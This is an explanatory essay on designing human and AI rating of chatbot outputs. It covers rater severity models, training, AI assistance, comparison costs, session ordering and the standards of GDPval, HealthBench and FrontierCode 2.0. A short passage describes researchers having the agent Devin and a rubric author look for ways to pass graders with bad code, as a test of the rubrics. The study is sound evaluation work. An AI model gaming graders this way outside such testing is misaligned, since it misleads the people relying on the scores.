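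With a single pass/fail question, the model needs only $\theta$ and $\alpha$. Suppose a strict rater with a severity of 1 passes 50% of chatbot Alder's answers, and a lenient rater with a severity of −1 passes 73% of chatbot Birch's. The raw pass rates favour Birch, but once the model adjusts for severity, Alder's quality is ln(0.50/0.50) + 1 = 1 and Birch's is ln(0.73/0.27) − 1, or about 0, so Alder is better.

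The model can estimate severity only if raters score some of the same answers or are linked through other raters. If the strict rater had seen only Alder's answers and the lenient one only Birch's, nobody could tell whether Alder's low scores came from a strict rater or a bad chatbot. The Measuring Hate Speech corpus, which Sachdeva and Boudol use, contains 50,070 comments labelled by 11,143 people. Seventy of the comments have more than 200 sets of ratings each and formed the basis for a common scale.

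*Paved with True Intents* (2026) assigned prompts in a way that made a student's strictness hard to separate from the harmfulness of the prompts. The researchers selected prompts that were hard for a set of models to classify, divided them into six bands by the models' scores, and gave each band to a different student. If one student was strict, that student's whole band would look more harmful than it was. All six students labelled the same 30 prompts in a pilot, which could show who was strict, but the researchers finalised the guidelines only afterwards, so the pilot may not reflect how strictly each student labelled later. Giving every student prompts from all six bands would have reduced this problem without adding any labelling.

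Rasch models can also detect a rating scale that doesn't work. When Sachdeva and Boudol had nine language models rate the comments, the models agreed well on a question about violence, with a chance-corrected alpha of 0.758. But the steps between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean more of the quality being measured. Human answers about genocide had shown a similar problem, and the corpus's creators reduced that question to two categories.

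In this form, the model assumes that a strict rater is equally strict about everything. It also doesn't separate strictness from a difference in values. If one psychiatrist insists that chatbots must identify themselves as AI, the model would treat that as strictness and adjust for it, although the psychiatrist may be right.

### Training raters

Most projects that describe their training use calibration sessions, in which raters label a small shared set and then discuss their differences. For *GuardTrace-VL* (2025), three AI safety experts labelled 50 samples and discussed the ambiguous ones until they agreed on all of them. They later reached a kappa of 0.74 on samples that all three had initially labelled differently. This agreement doesn't show that the discussions made the labels more accurate, because raters who have agreed on a rule will apply it consistently even if it is wrong.

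The *HarmThoughts* raters also met with the researchers to discuss disagreements and refine the definitions. The researchers then used the human labels as examples for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which labelled the full set of 56,931 sentences. They cite the similar proportions of human and machine labels as evidence of quality. But if people and a model each call half of the sentences harmful, they could still disagree on every one. Checking the model's labels on a sample of sentences would be a better test.

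Psychologists who study workplace appraisals favour frame-of-reference training. Trainees learn what each criterion means, rate sample performances, compare their ratings with the experts' agreed ratings, and hear the experts' reasons. This has generally made ratings more accurate in workplace studies. The training also gives raters quick feedback, which they rarely get otherwise and which Kahneman and Klein consider necessary for good intuition. But because trainees learn to match the experts' ratings, they also learn the experts' mistakes.

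Brief probability training also improved ordinary people's forecasts for a year or more, which is encouraging. But the benefits may not carry over to rating, because forecasters eventually find out whether they were right and raters usually don't.

To test whether training works, organisers can train a random half of the raters and then give all of them new outputs with planted errors. If the trained raters find more of the errors, the training improved their judgement. If they only agree with each other more, the training may have taught them to conform.

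Detailed guidelines suit questions about things raters can point to better than questions about vague concepts. Kraus and Kroll advise against trying to define vague concepts such as political speech exhaustively, because rigid rules can override raters' ordinary understanding. Clinicians who rated chatbots' responses to suicide risk agreed well when they used a detailed form, but the form mostly covers things a clinician can point to.

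### Non-experts with an AI assistant

Instead of hiring experts, a developer could give crowd workers an AI assistant, which looks promising where AI finds faults that people miss. On translations into Russian, for example, language models were better than non-experts at finding the errors that linguists had marked. But linguists confirmed fewer than half of the errors the models reported, so an assisted non-expert would have to tell real errors from false ones, which is hard without a linguist's knowledge.

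People tend to copy a suggestion when they can't judge it, as the inexperienced radiologists did with wrong advice. Even doctors who saw GPT-4's diagnoses before giving their own scored about the same as GPT-4 alone.

Before paying for assisted raters, a developer should compare them with the assistant working alone, judging both against a standard that experts set without seeing the assistant's suggestions. If the assisted raters do no better, they add cost without improving the results.

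AI assistance is safer when the rater can check it. A crowd worker can look up whether "the Earth's shadow falls on the Moon only during an eclipse", but would have to take "this answer is wrong" on trust. Cognition's projects also use AI assistance that can be checked, though their raters are experts. Lu and colleagues asked the company's coding agent, Devin, to find ways of getting a high score with bad code, which the experts could check by running the code. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes a later audit in which an agent found a security flaw in the original software behind a task, and people reviewed the finding before reporting it to the maintainers.

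### Single scores or comparisons?

Developers usually prefer to have raters compare two answers rather than score each one, because they expect comparisons to be easier and more consistent. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 graduate students, who had an hour of training and rated 720 pairs of chatbot answers. Each student judged the same answers both ways, at different times. The students agreed with each other about as much on single scores (weighted kappa 0.48) as on comparisons (0.43).

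However, a student's scores and direct comparison gave the same result, whether a winner or a tie, only 60% of the time. Few of the answers that divided students in one format also divided them in the other, so most disagreement did not arise simply because some answers were hard to judge. Dsouza and Kovatchev had deliberately left "quality" undefined, and students may have considered different qualities when they saw one answer than when they saw two.

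Dsouza and Kovatchev also show how filtering can make a dataset look better than it is. When they removed the roughly 10% of single ratings with the largest disagreements, kappa rose to 0.70, but it was bound to rise because they had selected the remaining items for agreement.

Comparisons can cost much more. In *Which Method(s) to Pick when Evaluating Large Language Models with Humans?*, Popp, Keck and colleagues paid people €12 an hour to rate eight chatbot texts in four ways and estimated how many participants each method would need to detect differences between the texts.

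| Method | Minutes per person | People needed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score each text | 26 | 13 | €69 |
| Answer yes/no questions about each text | 33 | 160 | €1,044 |
| Pick the best and worst of four | 38 | 153 | €1,170 |
| Compare every pair | 61 | 187 | €2,297 |

The estimates of how many people are needed are rough because they depend on differences observed in a small pilot. The time per person is more certain because it depends on the number of pairs to compare. Eight texts make 28 pairs, and 16 would make 120. Three of the five people interviewed about the comparisons found them tedious or exhausting, and some resorted to skimming.

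Scores are a sensible default when there are many systems. Comparisons are worth the extra effort when two systems are close in quality, because the same person sees both answers at once, so a change in the rater's standard over the session affects both answers equally.

### A schedule for the session

The experiments on order and labels suggest the following routine:

1. Hide who or what produced each output. Style can still give it away, as when Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from filenames but left in OpenAI's frequent em dashes. Organisers can ask raters to guess the source, but only after they have finished rating.
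2. Start with about ten warm-up items that cover the full range of quality, and don't count them. Raters then set their standard before the real items arrive. The warm-ups should not come from the systems under test.
3. Shuffle the items separately for each rater. In comparisons, show each answer first half of the time.
4. Keep sessions short or divide them into blocks with breaks. Spread the repeats and known items over all the blocks.
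5. Collect each rater's verdict before any discussion or machine suggestion, and keep it even if the rater later changes it.
6. Record the order of the items, the side on which each answer appeared, and the time spent.

When raters see several systems' answers to the same question together, a full shuffle isn't always practical. Four systems can appear in 24 orders, but the four orders ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB are enough. Across these four, each system appears once in every position and comes directly after every other system once. If raters use the four orders equally often, no system follows the best one more often than the others do.

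Balanced orders make the comparison between systems fair, but a developer who needs accurate scores for individual answers also has to model the order. For single scores, a simple model is

$$Y = q - \alpha + \beta\,p + \gamma\,t + \text{noise}$$

where $Y$ is the rating, $q$ is the answer's quality, $\alpha$ is the rater's severity, $p$ is the quality of the previous answer as judged by other raters, and $t$ is the item's place in the session. A negative $\beta$ means contrast, a positive $\beta$ means assimilation, and $\gamma$ shows whether scores drift over time. For comparisons, the model needs a term for which answer came first. Random order makes these estimates trustworthy, because it keeps good answers from systematically coming late or following other good answers.

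### How three benchmarks set their standards

The benchmarks GDPval, HealthBench and FrontierCode 2.0 all rely on professionals, but use them differently. In GDPval, professionals from the same occupation compare each AI output with a human's work. Patwardhan and colleagues accepted fewer than 10% of the people who applied to write its tasks, and recruited more professionals to help with grading. Direct comparison can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but it requires new human judgements for every model.

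Reviewing one AI output took a professional 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at median wages. Patwardhan and colleagues collected nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, or 1,980 per model. At that rate, grading one model would take about 3,600 hours and cost about $170,000. The actual cost could be lower, because professionals probably get faster once they know a task, or higher, because those with long experience earn more than the median.

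For HealthBench, experts wrote down their standards in advance. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey of medical AI, reports that 262 physicians who had worked in 60 countries helped build the benchmark, and that physicians wrote the rubrics for its 5,000 health conversations. Developers can reuse these rubrics for every new model, but someone still has to interpret them, and physicians often disagreed about whether an answer met the criteria.

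FrontierCode 2.0 documents its standards most thoroughly. More than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. They also define blocking criteria, which a change must meet for them to accept it, and an AI system that fails any of these scores zero. Automated tests check whatever they can, and a language model judges qualities such as readability.

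To test a rubric, Lu and colleagues had its author play a lazy or dishonest programmer and try to pass with bad code. The author also wrote a valid solution unlike the expected one, to check that the rubric accepted it, and four solutions of different quality, to check that their scores differed. Organisers could do the same for any rubric. For a question about the Moon's phases, they could write a polished answer that wrongly attributes them to Earth's shadow and a clumsy but correct one, and see which scores higher.

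Preparing the 150 tasks in FrontierCode 1.0 took at least 6,000 hours of expert time. Grading two models with GDPval's method, at 109 minutes a comparison, would take more. Once FrontierCode's tasks are ready, testing another model needs hardly any human work. GDPval's method makes sense for a few models or for work whose faults are hard to predict, while FrontierCode's makes sense for a benchmark that will test many models on similar tasks.

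Each maintainer also decides what to accept into a particular project, so their style preferences are the right standard for it. No physician has the authority to decide how cautious a chatbot should be for everyone, which is a reason to ask many physicians and report where they differ.

FrontierCode 2.0 may, however, be stricter than real maintainers. Cognition reports that in 80% of its tasks, the reference solution differs from the change made in the original project, often because reviewers had found subtle problems with that change. A model could therefore fail for code that a busy maintainer would have accepted. The stricter standard separates models better, with eight models scoring from 44% to 55% on version 1.1 and from 18% to 46% on version 2.0, although the new tasks are also larger.

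A win rate like GDPval's doesn't show how bad the losses are. Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals review tasks on which GPT-5 had lost to a human. The professionals rated about 3% of its outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, and judged GPT-5's work better in about 23% of cases. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know about the catastrophic outputs, which blocking criteria would catch if the people who wrote them had anticipated the fault.

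Automatic graders can make GDPval's method cheaper. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a small Gemini model uses a rubric to compare AI and human work on GDPval tasks, with the source of each output hidden and positions balanced. Three language models used as graders agreed with each other 72% to 77% of the time, but they may share mistakes. Patwardhan and colleagues found that their GPT-5-based grader matched professionals less well on outputs from OpenAI's more capable models, perhaps because models tend to favour their own writing. Professionals also agreed less with each other when the outputs were strong. A developer that can afford only a few hundred expert judgements should therefore use most of them on outputs from the best models.
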